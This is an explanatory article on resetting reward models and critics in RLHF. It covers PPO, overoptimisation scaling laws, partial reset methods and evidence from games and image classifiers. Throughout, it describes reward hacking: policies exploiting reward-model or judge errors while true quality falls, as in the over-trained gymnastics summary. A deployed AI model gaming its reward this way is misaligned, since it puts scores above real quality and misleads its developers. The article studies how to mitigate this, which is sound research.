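# Resetting reward models and critics to reduce reward hacking

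## What are reward models, critics and resets?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model using people's judgments of its answers. A training run can involve millions of answers, too many for people to grade, so developers collect a limited set of judgments and fit a neural network, called the reward model, to them. The reward model then scores everything the language model writes during training. The language model being trained is called the policy. Many set-ups add a critic (or value network), which predicts how much reward the policy will collect from a given point in an answer onward.

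Reward models and critics both learn from data and can keep mistakes from early in training. A policy trained against them may learn to exploit those mistakes. Resets are one proposed fix. Partway through training, developers replace some or all of a network's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) with fresh random values or values from an earlier stage, then continue training. Most experiments with resets have used games and simulated control tasks, not language models. Whether resets also help in RLHF depends on how the parts of an RLHF run interact and where their mistakes come from.

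### One run of RLHF

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) built an early version of the loop for language models in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*. The best-known version is the one Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used to make OpenAI's InstructGPT in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a pretrained model learns to imitate human-written answers to about 13,000 prompts. The resulting SFT model is the starting point for all the later steps.

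The next stage collects comparisons. The model writes several answers to a prompt and a labeller ranks them. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers at a time, and a ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs. No network is trained at this stage. The labels are noisy, since two labellers agreed only about 73% of the time.

The reward model starts as a copy of the SFT model. Developers remove the final layer, which outputs words, and put in its place a small layer that outputs a single number. That small layer is the head, and the rest of the network is the backbone. To turn scores into predictions about labellers, they use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a labeller picks $y_1$ over $y_0$ is

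$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

A lead of one point means a predicted 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the average of

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over the labelled pairs, where $y_w$ is the answer that won and $y_l$ the one that lost. If the winner already leads by two points, the loss is about 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is about 2.13, and the weights get a strong push.

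Only differences between scores enter the formula, so adding ten points to every score changes nothing. Ouyang and colleagues set the zero point by shifting the scores so that the human-written answers averaged zero. Resetting a reward model by retraining it from scratch can change the zero point, and a critic fitted to the old scores would then be off by a constant.

Now the policy trains. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimization (PPO), and the reward it maximises has two parts:

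$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The first part is the reward model's score. The second is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy $\pi$ for making an answer much more likely than it was under a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally a frozen copy of the SFT model. With $\beta$ at 0.05, an answer whose log-probability has risen by 20 loses one point. One round of PPO goes roughly like this:

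1. The policy writes answers to a batch of prompts.
2. The reward model scores each finished answer, and the reference policy supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. The critic predicts, at every token (word or piece of a word), the reward still to come. The gap between the prediction and what followed tells PPO which tokens to make more likely.
4. The policy's weights change, but PPO clips the update: once a token's probability has moved by some set proportion, often 20%, moving it further in the same direction earns nothing.
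5. The critic's weights change too, to shrink the squared error between its predictions and the rewards that this batch collected.

The loop then repeats with the slightly changed policy. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (Besta, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) explains why PPO treats the two scoring networks differently. A frozen reward model gives the policy a fixed target, but the critic estimates how much reward the current policy will get, so it has to keep learning as the policy changes.

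| Stage | Policy | Reward model | Critic | KL reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Trains | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Collecting comparisons | Frozen, writes answers | None yet | None yet | None yet |
| Fitting the reward model | Frozen | Trains | None yet | None yet |
| PPO | Trains | Frozen | Trains | Frozen |

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) initialized the critic with the reward model's weights, and InstructGPT did the same. In such a run, the two networks start with identical backbones, including any errors the reward model learned.

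Some current systems have no critic. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) presents as a more efficient variant of PPO, drops the critic and instead compares several answers to the same prompt with one another. Recent reasoning models often use GRPO, according to Besta and colleagues, and those systems have no critic to reset. But *T1* (2026), a project that trains an agent to work in a computer terminal, still runs PPO with a separate critic of 122 billion parameters, the same size as the policy.

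### Reward hacking

Reward hacking, or overoptimisation, is what happens when the policy's score on the reward model keeps rising while the quality people care about stalls or falls. Measuring it takes a second opinion on quality, and human opinions are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, got around this by letting a large reward model stand in for people. Their "gold" model, with 6 billion parameters, labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. They fitted smaller proxy reward models to those labels, trained policies against the proxies, and checked the results against the gold model. The proxy score climbed throughout, while the gold score rose, peaked and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed

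$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the runs (this $\beta$ is not the penalty strength above). The curve peaks where $\log d = \alpha/\beta - 1$. Past that point, every further step away from the initial policy lowers true quality.

The same thing happens when real people judge the outputs. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisers against one reward model with increasing optimisation pressure, and asked labellers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light pressure improved the summaries, but under heavy pressure the reward model's scores became anti-correlated with the labellers' preferences. For a post by a 28-year-old who would like to learn gymnastics, an over-trained policy wrote a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly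 postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???"

Newer models still show this pattern. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with a language model grading each answer against a list of criteria. The score from a stronger judge peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. The training judge was an off-the-shelf language model, not a reward model fitted to preferences, so gaps in a scorer are enough to produce reward hacking even when there are no leftovers from earlier rounds of preference data for a reset to clear.

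The gold score rises first and falls later because the reward model learned human preferences from labelled pairs of the SFT model's answers, and as the policy improves, its answers stop resembling those. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) work this out formally in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A reward model can rarely match human preferences exactly, so fitting it trades accuracy on some answers for accuracy on others, and favours the kind of answers in its training data. Different weights would usually be more accurate on a later policy's answers, and even unlimited labels from the old policy would not close this gap.

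By chance alone, a reward model would score some unfamiliar answers too high and others too low. Optimisation moves the policy towards answers with high scores, so it favours the ones the reward model overrates. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the problem "decision-dependent" because training the policy changes where the reward model has to extrapolate. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) found a sign of this in their reward model's internal representation, where hacked answers were outliers, far from the cluster of SFT answers.

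However, reward models have some weaknesses from the start. Stiennon and colleagues had labellers improve summaries with small edits. When the edits also made a summary shorter, people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the largest reward model tested scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. A length bias of this size does little harm on ordinary answers, but it does more once a policy has trained against the reward model for thousands of steps.

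### Three kinds of stale error

A stale error is a mistake that a reward model or critic still has from earlier data or an earlier policy. Stale errors all produce wrong scores, but they have different causes, and a reset does not fix all of them.

The simplest cause is missing data. No labeller saw a summary like the gymnastics one, so nothing in the training set marks it as bad. Resetting the reward model and retraining it on the same pairs adds no information about such summaries, although the new model may score them differently. New labels on the policy's current outputs do help. Ouyang and colleagues note that developers can repeat the training loop with such labels, but most of the comparisons in their own work came from the supervised models.

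New labels may not help for long, either. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), a proxy reward model learned to predict the scores of a more expensive expert model and was updated during training. In the version that learned from scores alone, each update brought the proxy back into agreement with the expert, but the policy over-optimised it again within 200 steps. Each failure looks like a case of missing data, since ordinary training absorbed the correction without a reset and the policy then exploited another gap.

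With unabsorbed data, the correcting labels exist but the weights do not reflect them. Suppose the first batch of labels mostly favoured long answers, and a later batch contains hundreds of pairs in which the padded answer lost. If developers continue training from the current weights (a warm start), the network may keep overrating length. It may have overfitted its early data in a way that damages later learning (primacy bias), or it may have lost some of its ability to learn from new data (loss of plasticity). Ziegler and colleagues did not test this, because they carried over no reward-model weights. Each of their 19 retrainings started from the original language model with a new random head and went once through all the labels collected so far.

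A reset works only if the data is right. *Controllable AI* (2026) describes research on preferences that drift over time, which makes old labels outdated. A fresh network trained on those labels would learn the outdated preference again, so the method in that research gives older labels less weight.

The remaining cause is critic lag, which occurs when the policy has changed but the critic's predictions still describe the earlier version. PPO's ordinary critic updates are meant to correct this, and they can be enough. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) tests a value estimator that uses the policy's internal states as input. Every 40 training steps, the paper compares the estimator's predictions with the rewards earned by eight newly sampled answers per prompt. The error stayed stable while the policy improved.

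However, some critic errors occur because the critic never learned to make a particular judgment, not because of lag. *TPPO* (2026) examines whether PPO critics can tell if an answer is getting better or worse as it goes along. They got the direction right 50.34% of the time at the first checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, which is about chance.

Of these three causes, a reset directly addresses only unabsorbed data. It adds no labels, so it cannot fill a gap in them. It also gives a lagging critic no information about the new policy, and wiping the critic erases what it had already learned. If a critic has trained on many rewards from the new policy and its predictions still haven't changed, however, the problem has become unabsorbed data, and a reset might help. These are predictions based on how the parts work, and the experiments on resets test them.

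### What developers can reset

Four parts of an RLHF run can be reset: the reward model, the critic, the policy and the KL reference. Resetting the reward model changes what the policy is trained to maximize. Resetting the critic does not, because the critic only predicts the rewards the policy receives. In a hacked run, a perfectly accurate critic would predict the hacked scores. Resetting the policy, usually to the SFT model, removes both the good and bad behavior it learned during RLHF. Resetting the KL reference replaces one frozen copy with another, which changes which answers the KL penalty discourages without erasing anything from the networks being trained.

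A reset can also be partial. For example, it can cover only the head, or move all the weights part of the way back towards fresh values.

Published experiments often change several of these things at once. When Ackermann and colleagues switch to a new reward model, they also reset the critic, clear the optimiser's running averages and move the KL reference to the latest policy. They collect no new labelled pairs, but reweight the existing ones towards what the current policy writes. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) restarts the reward model from the same base network with a random head in every round. But each round also uses new labels from a gold model, and some runs return the policy to the SFT model as well. The restarted weights are therefore only one possible reason for any improvement in the gold score.

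"Reset" also has an older, unrelated meaning in reinforcement learning. Resetting an environment means returning a game or simulated robot to its starting position so that another attempt can begin. In RLHF, an attempt is one prompt and one answer, so the environment resets whenever the policy gets a new prompt. This doesn't change any network's weights.

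## How does a partial reset work?

Every partial reset needs a rule for computing the new weights from the current ones and a set of replacement values. In the notation of Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, the new weights are

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = R(\theta_{\text{init}}, \theta),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the current weights and $\theta_{\text{init}}$ for a fresh random draw, made the same way as at the start of training. The methods differ only in $R$.

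The reset rule $R$ overwrites weights based on where they sit or how little the network uses them, not on whether they carry a stale error. The reset therefore removes the error only if it happens to overwrite the weights that carry it and later training doesn't reintroduce it.

### Replacing whole layers

The simplest rule replaces some layers and leaves the others alone:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = m \odot \theta + (1-m) \odot \theta_{\text{init}}.$$

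Here $m$ is a list of ones and zeros, one for each weight, and $\odot$ means elementwise multiplication. Weights with a one in $m$ keep their values, and the rest get fresh values.

Developers can reset only the head of a reward model by setting $m$ to zero for the head and to one everywhere else. If the backbone outputs 4,096 numbers, the head has 4,096 weights, while the whole network may have billions. The backbone keeps everything it has learned, including any features that led the old head to overrate long answers. A new head trained on the same comparisons can learn to rely on those features again.

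A reset can replace anything from the final layer to the whole network. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reset agents that play Atari games or control simulated robots. They replaced the final layer of a five-layer network in one agent, the last three of seven layers in another, and the whole of a three-layer network in a third. Layer-wise re-initialization, which Zaidi and colleagues took from earlier work, resets the last layers several times but never the first block of layers. After one stage of training it replaces everything beyond the first block, after the next stage everything beyond the second block, and so on.

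When $m$ is zero everywhere, the reset is full and only the data carries over. Nikishin and colleagues kept the replay buffer, which stores the agent's past experience, and they attribute the agents' quick recovery after each reset to it. When they also emptied the buffer, performance was much worse. For a reward model, the equivalent of the buffer is the set of labelled comparisons.

After a full reset, a network uses much of its training to relearn what it lost. Zaidi and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, giving every method the same number of training steps. One method restarted the whole network at each stage and trained it partly on the previous network's predictions. It reached 84.0% accuracy, about the same as the 83.8% from ordinary training. Shrink-and-perturb, which keeps part of every weight, reached 88.8%.

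### Moving every weight part of the way

Shrink-and-perturb comes from Ash and Adams (2020), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*. When new data arrives, each weight becomes

$$\theta_i \leftarrow \lambda\,\theta_i + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2), \qquad 0<\lambda<1.$$

In practice they took the noise $p$ from a scaled-down, newly initialised network, because different layers need noise of different sizes. Zaidi and colleagues write that version as

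$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{init}},$$

and settled on $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$. Setting $\lambda$ to one and $\gamma$ to zero gives a plain warm start, and the reverse gives a full reset.

Shrinking the weights lets comparisons that the model had already fitted influence it again, alongside the new ones. In a simple network with $L$ layers, no constant terms and no normalisation, multiplying every weight by $\lambda$ multiplies the output by $\lambda^L$. When $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, the outputs keep their order but move closer together, so the model's predictions become less confident. Suppose a three-layer reward model scores the winning answer four points above the losing one. After shrinking with $\lambda = 0.6$, the lead is $4 \times 0.6^3 \approx 0.86$ points, and the predicted chance that the winner wins drops from 98% to 70%. Under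 the Bradley-Terry loss, the size of a pair's gradient with respect to the scores is one minus that chance, so it grows from 0.018 to 0.30.

Ash and Adams saw this imbalance in image classifiers. In warm-started networks, new images produced much larger gradients than images from the previous round, and shrinking evened them out. The exact scaling rule doesn't hold for language models, whose normalisation layers cancel part of the change. Shrinking also suits reward models better than critics. A shrunken reward model may still rank answers correctly, but a critic has to predict the actual amount of reward, so shrinking its outputs makes its predictions wrong until it has retrained.

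Ash and Adams found that shrinking only the last layer did not fix the problem with warm starts. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking made training much slower and only partly closed the gap with training from scratch. The last-layer result is a reason to doubt head-only resets when overfitting is the cause, though shrinking a head is not quite the same as replacing it.

The pull can also be towards an earlier checkpoint. With $\theta_{\text{pre}}$ for the pretrained weights, the rule is

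$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta + (1-\lambda)\,\theta_{\text{pre}}.$$

*Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) describes a gradual version of this called L2 Init. It adds a penalty $\alpha\lVert\theta-\theta_0\rVert^2$ to the training loss, where $\theta_0$ holds the weights from the start of training. With a step size of $\eta$, plain gradient descent moves each weight a fraction $2\eta\alpha$ of the way back to its starting value at every step, on top of the ordinary update. Weights that matter to the loss stay where they are useful, while the rest drift back to their starting values, which are those of the pretrained checkpoint if training began from a pretrained model.

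Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, use a moving target instead. They train one network quickly, keep a second whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first's, and periodically reset the first to match the second. This preserves useful knowledge, but it also preserves errors that have lasted for most of the run, because they are in the average too.

### Resetting the parts a network hardly uses

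Other methods leave most of the network alone and replace individual units (the artificial neurons that make up a layer). ReDo, from Sokar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *The Dormant Neuron Phenomenon in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives unit $i$ in a layer of $H$ units the score

$$s_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_x|h_i(x)|}{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k \mathbb{E}_x|h_k(x)|},$$

where $h_i(x)$ is the unit's output for input $x$. A unit with a score of 0.1 is a tenth as active as the average unit in its layer. Every 1,000 training steps, ReDo looks for units at or below a threshold, usually 0.1. It gives them fresh random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero.

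Continual backpropagation, from Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, also counts how strongly later layers draw on a unit. It keeps a running average for each one:

$$u_i \leftarrow \eta\,u_i + (1-\eta)\,|h_i|\sum_k |w_{ik}|,$$

where $w_{ik}$ are the unit's outgoing weights and $\eta$, here a decay rate, is 0.99. It replaces only the least useful units, and very slowly. In one experiment, a layer of 512 units lost about one unit every 200 updates. A new unit has outgoing weights of zero and therefore a usefulness of zero, so the algorithm protects it from replacement until it has had time to learn.

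These methods barely change what the network outputs, because the old unit contributed almost nothing and the new one contributes nothing until training gives it nonzero outgoing weights. A reward model that overrates long answers will still overrate them just after the reset. It has more usable units for learning the correction, but that correction has to come from the data. Resetting active units instead does not solve this. When Sokar and colleagues recycled the most active units, or random ones, performance collapsed.

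Dormant units also seem more likely in critics than in reward models, because a critic's targets shift as the policy changes, while a reward model usually trains on a fixed set of labels. Sokar and colleagues found that the number of dormant units in an image classifier fell over time when the labels were fixed, but rose when they reshuffled the labels every 20 passes through the data.

A partial reset can replace whole units or single weights. Hernandez-Garcia, Dohare and colleagues (2025) compared the two on image classifiers in *Reinitializing weights vs units for maintaining plasticity in neural networks*. Their method for resetting weights scores each weight $w$ by $|w \cdot g_w|$, where $g_w$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. The score estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were zero. Weights that score far below their layer's average get new random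 values.

On a sequence of 1,000 digit-recognition tasks, resetting units and resetting weights both worked in a network with 100 units per layer. Resetting units did worse when the layers had only ten units, or when the network used layer normalisation, which rescales each layer's activity to a standard range. Resetting weights worked at both layer sizes, with or without layer normalisation. Transformers normally use such normalisation, so the result favours resetting weights in language models. In a vision transformer, however, resetting weights reduced the loss of plasticity but did not prevent it, and worked only after the researchers changed how the normalisation layers were parameterised.

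A third option is to reset units by degrees. McCutcheon, Chatzaroulas and Fallah (2026), in *Calibrated Partial Resets*, argue that replacing a unit outright causes sudden weight changes that can destabilise reinforcement learning. They move each unit's incoming weights $W_i$ towards a fresh draw $\xi_i$:

$$W_i \leftarrow (1-r_i)\,W_i + r_i\,\xi_i.$$

The method also multiplies the unit's outgoing weights by $1-r_i$. The fraction $r_i$ is largest for units of below-average usefulness and close to zero for very useful ones. With the default setting, a little-used unit moves 1.5% of the way at each reset.

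### One update on three weights

The table shows each rule applied once to a toy reward model with two weights in its backbone and one in its head. Shrink-and-perturb uses $\lambda = 0.4$ and $\gamma = 0.1$, so the first weight becomes $0.4 \times 2.0 + 0.1 \times 0.3 = 0.83$.

| | Backbone weight A | Backbone weight B | Head weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current value | 2.0 | 0.1 | −1.0 |
| Fresh random draw | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
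| Pretrained value | 1.2 | 0.5 | none |
| New head only | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Full random reset | 0.3 | −0.2 | 0.4 |
| Pretrained backbone, new head | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Shrink-and-perturb | 0.83 | 0.02 | −0.36 |
| Halfway to pretrained backbone and new head | 1.6 | 0.3 | −0.3 |
| Replace the smallest weight | 2.0 | −0.2 | −1.0 |

Shrink-and-perturb roughly keeps the ratio between the two large weights, which preserves much of what the network computes. The noise matters most for weight B because it was already small. The head has no pretrained value, so its replacement has to be random.

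### Why a pretrained backbone changes the choice

Most research on resets uses networks that started with random weights, so resetting them to random weights loses only the training they have had since. A reward model starts from a language model pretrained on an enormous amount of text. Randomizing the backbone would erase that pretraining, and tens of thousands of comparisons could not restore the lost language ability. In RLHF, a "fresh" reward model is therefore usually the pretrained checkpoint with a new random head. Ziegler and colleagues used this at each retraining, and Wolf and colleagues used it in each round.

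Shrinking towards zero has the same drawback in a milder form. Write the current backbone as $\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \Delta$, where $\Delta$ is everything that later training changed. The two kinds of partial reset then give

$$\text{towards zero: } \lambda\,\theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,\Delta + \gamma\,\theta_{\text{init}}, \qquad \text{towards the checkpoint: } \theta_{\text{pre}} + \lambda\,\Delta.$$

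Shrink-and-perturb weakens the pretraining as much as the later changes, while pulling the weights towards the checkpoint weakens only the later changes. Those changes, $\Delta$, include what the reward model has correctly learned about preferences as well as its stale errors, and the pull reduces both by the same factor. The choice of checkpoint also matters for a critic, because if the critic began as a copy of the reward model, returning it to its starting weights brings back any errors it inherited.

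Small random changes to a pretrained network do not necessarily harm it. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues cite research in which shrink-and-perturb made pretrained models converge twice as fast during fine-tuning. *Restoring Neural Network Plasticity for Faster Transfer Learning* (2026) takes a more selective approach with vision models, resetting only the weights close to zero before fine-tuning.

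Ash and Adams also studied when a pretrained start stops being useful. They trained an image classifier on one dataset and then on varying amounts of another. The pretrained start often helped when the second dataset was small, but with more data a random start frequently did better. Preference datasets are tiny compared with pretraining data, so starting a reward model from the pretrained language model is almost certainly right. Resets concern a separate decision, whether to start from last round's reward model.

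Pretraining can itself reduce plasticity, though. In *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026) trained GPT-style models on eight languages in turn, with 5 billion tokens of each per cycle. After every cycle, they measured how efficiently a copy of the model learned Vietnamese. Models with 5 and 12 million parameters got worse at this after the first cycle. An 83-million-parameter model began to decline only after the seventh, or 280 billion tokens, and the largest model, with 314 million parameters, went longer without declining. A single round of reward-model training on, for example, 100,000 pairs of 500-token answers uses 100 million tokens, which is probably far too few to cause this kind of damage. Returning to the pretrained checkpoint would not repair damage that pretraining had already done.

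Standard training methods don't seem to prevent plasticity loss either. In *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks*, Lyle, Zheng and colleagues found that combining layer normalisation with weight decay (which pulls weights towards zero) preserved plasticity very effectively. The language models in the Vietnamese experiment used both and still lost some plasticity.

### The warm-start gap

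The basic evidence that old weights can impair learning from new data comes from Ash and Adams's experiments with image classifiers. They split a training set at random into two halves and trained a network on one half until it converged. They then trained it further on the full set. For comparison, they trained a second network, starting from new random weights, only on the full set. Both networks fitted the training images about equally well, but the one first trained on half the data usually did worse on images that neither had seen.

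| Images, network and optimiser | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, SGD | 56.2% | 51.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet, Adam | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet, Adam | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| SVHN, ResNet, Adam | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| SVHN, three-layer network, Adam | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| CIFAR-10, logistic regression, Adam | 33.8% | 33.3% |

ResNet is a deep image network, SGD and Adam are training algorithms, and SVHN is a set of photographed house numbers. Logistic regression, which has no hidden layers, got only slightly worse.

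The two halves came from the same source, so the early data was not wrong, outdated or unusual. Still, a few passes through it alone were enough to do harm. Some settings of the learning rate and batch size closed the gap, but those runs took about as long as starting over, apparently because the network forgot its earlier training. When images arrived 1,000 at a time, the gap widened with each addition. Shrink-and-perturb with $\lambda = 0.6$ matched the accuracy of retraining from scratch in much less time.

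However, Ash and Adams trained without data augmentation (randomly cropping or flipping the images) and without lowering the learning rate over time. Zaidi and colleagues trained over 15,000 image classifiers to test how much these omissions mattered. Most of their tests used a fixed dataset, so no new labels arrived at the resets. Without other safeguards against overfitting, shrink-and-perturb raised accuracy from 83.8% to 88.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 55.5% to 63.1% on CIFAR-100. With well-tuned augmentation, learning-rate schedules and weight decay, accuracy went from 95.0% to 94.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 77.9% to 77.5% on CIFAR-100. Zaidi and colleagues also repeated the warm-start experiment with data arriving in five batches, and the gap disappeared when they used all these safeguards.

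That considerably weakens the case for resets, but not for every kind of training. Dohare and colleagues used similar safeguards on CIFAR-100, but they added five new classes at a time, rather than more images of the same kind, and kept all the old images. The warm-started network was ahead at first, fell behind after 40 classes, and finished 5% less accurate than one trained from scratch. Continual backpropagation removed the deficit. So the gap seems to depend on how often the data changes and by how much. Updating a reward model once or twice resembles the experiments of Zaidi and colleagues, while updating it for dozens of rounds as the policy changes may be closer to those of Dohare and colleagues.

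### Noisy labels

Resets kept their advantage alongside well-tuned safeguards in one setting, where some training labels were wrong. Zaidi and colleagues gave random labels to 20% or 40% of the training images but not to the test images. Both shrink-and-perturb and layer-wise re-initialization improved accuracy, and the benefit grew with the noise. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, with 40% random labels, shrink-and-perturb raised accuracy by over 15 percentage points when the network also learned from its own predictions before the reset. Training for fewer passes did not produce the same benefit.

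Their proposed explanation is that networks tend to learn mislabelled examples late and in their deeper layers. Repeated resets interrupt training before the network has confidently memorised these examples, but it can quickly relearn the correctly labelled majority. This fits the finding that layer-wise re-initialization, which resets the deeper layers most often, did best here.

Preference labels are noisy too. If every comparison had one right answer and labellers made independent mistakes at a rate $e$, they would agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$, so the 73% agreement among InstructGPT's labellers would put $e$ at about 16%. That is close to the error rate in the 20% noise setting on CIFAR-10, where about 18% of labels were wrong because a random label is right one time in ten. By this rough measure, preference data is noisy enough for resets to be worth trying.

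These experiments did not test whether the image results carry over to preferences. The CIFAR classifiers went through their data 200 times, which left plenty of time to memorise mistakes, while Ziegler and colleagues' reward models went through theirs once. Labellers' disagreements also aren't random, since some reflect close calls or real differences in taste. If labellers consistently favour long answers, a network can learn that pattern early, and after a reset it would learn it again from the same labels.

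### Practical choices

How often to reset depends on the rest of the training recipe. In Zaidi and colleagues' runs without other safeguards, splitting training into 5 to 20 stages worked best, but with all the safeguards in place, every additional stage lowered accuracy. For Atari agents, Sokar and colleagues tried between 5 and 50 last-layer resets per run and found 25 best. In RLHF, a natural time to reset the reward model is when a new batch of labels arrives, because developers can finish retraining it before the policy trains on its scores. A critic has no such break unless developers pause the policy. Nikishin and colleagues resumed normal training immediately after each reset, so their agents acted and learned with half-trained networks for a while.

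The optimiser needs attention as well. Adam, the usual choice, keeps a running average of past gradients for every weight:

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)\,g,$$

where $g$ is the latest gradient and $\beta_1$ is normally 0.9. It keeps a similar average of squared gradients. If developers replace a weight but keep these averages, the first updates push the new weight in a direction that suited the old one. After ten updates the old average still has 35% of its original influence.

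In *Resetting the Optimizer in Deep RL*, Asadi, Fakoor and Sabach (2023) measured how quickly such averages go out of date. Their Atari agent learns to predict future reward by fitting targets that stay fixed for thousands of steps and then change. The similarity between Adam's average and the current gradient was 0.389 just before a change and −0.002 just after it, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. Clearing the averages at each change improved scores in most games, even though the agent kept all its network weights and its replay buffer. Researchers who reset a critic and its optimiser together therefore cannot attribute the whole improvement to the new weights.

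These experiments relied on retained data, which is the hardest part to carry over to language models. The game-playing agents had replay buffers, and two of the three that Nikishin and colleagues tested stored all their past experience. A reward model can likewise always be retrained on its saved labelled comparisons. But PPO normally discards each batch of answers after a few updates, so a newly reset critic has to learn from answers the policy has yet to write. Developers could save earlier answers, but those would come from an older policy.

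## What have resets done for critics in games and simulated control?

In most experiments on critic resets, agents play Atari games or control simulated robots. The game or simulator provides the rewards, so there is no reward model. The critic predicts the total reward that will follow an action. Some agents also have an actor, a separate network that picks the actions and corresponds to the policy in RLHF.

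### Damage from early data

Nikishin and colleagues tested whether too much training on early experience could permanently harm an agent. They used Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), which trains an actor and a critic together, to teach a simulated four-legged robot to run. SAC normally updates its networks once for each step the agent takes in the simulation. In the "heavy priming" condition, the agent collected 100 data points, trained on them for 100,000 updates, and then returned to normal training. It had not recovered after almost a million new steps. A penalty on large weights did not help at any of the eleven strengths they tried.

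Nobody would train an agent like that in practice, but SAC also performed poorly on the same task with a milder setup of nine updates per step from the start. Nikishin and colleagues then gave this agent's replay buffer to a new agent with the same design but fresh random weights. The new agent improved rapidly and came close to the best possible performance. The failed agent had therefore collected enough information to do the task, but its networks had not learned from it. This is the clearest known case of unabsorbed data, the kind of stale error that a reset should fix. It doesn't show whether the actor or the critic caused the failure, since the new agent had fresh versions of both.

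### Resets during ordinary training

Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to reset part of the agent at regular intervals and keep the replay buffer. They tried this on SAC and on two agents that learn from images, SPR and DrQ.

| Agent | Tasks | What they reset | Interval | Score without resets | Score with resets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 26 Atari games | Last of the critic's five layers | 20,000 steps | 0.380 | 0.478 |
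| SAC | 10 control tasks | All of the actor and critic | 200,000 steps | 501 | 656 |
| DrQ | 19 control tasks | Last three of seven layers in the actor and critic | 200,000 steps | 569 | 762 |

The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of all runs to limit the influence of extreme results. On the Atari 100k benchmark, an agent gets 100,000 steps per game, about two hours of play. Atari scores are scaled so that random play gets zero and a human tester gets one. Scores on the simulated control tasks go up to about 1,000. SPR has no actor and picks the action with the highest predicted reward, so resetting its critic immediately changes how it plays.

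Resets raised SPR's score in 18 of the 26 games and lowered it in eight, including a drop from 2.1 to −9.0 in Pong. The ordinary mean rose from 0.578 to 0.911, a much larger gain than in the interquartile mean, but over half of that gain came from Up N Down, where the score rose from about 8,900 to 60,200. The SAC result is less certain than the other two because its 95% confidence intervals overlap (389 to 609 without resets and 549 to 753 with them).

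Each score in the table is also the best that the agent reached across several training settings. The most important setting was the replay ratio, as these results for SAC show:

| Updates per step | SAC without resets | SAC with resets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 401 |
| 9 | 459 | 628 |
| 32 | 301 | 651 |
| 128 | 149 | 584 |
| 256 | 39 | 520 |

Resets made SAC perform worse at its usual one update per step. At 32 updates per step, they more than doubled its score, mainly because the agent without resets had deteriorated so much. Still, the best result with resets was well above the best without them, so besides repairing the damage from a bad setting, resets let the agent learn more from the same experience.

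SPR followed the same pattern, gaining over 40% from resets at four updates per step. Resets also helped SPR more when the critic's training targets were noisier. These targets add up the rewards from the next few steps and use the critic's own prediction for the rewards after that. Counting more steps makes the targets noisier. Resets gave no improvement with three steps but up to 40% with 20.

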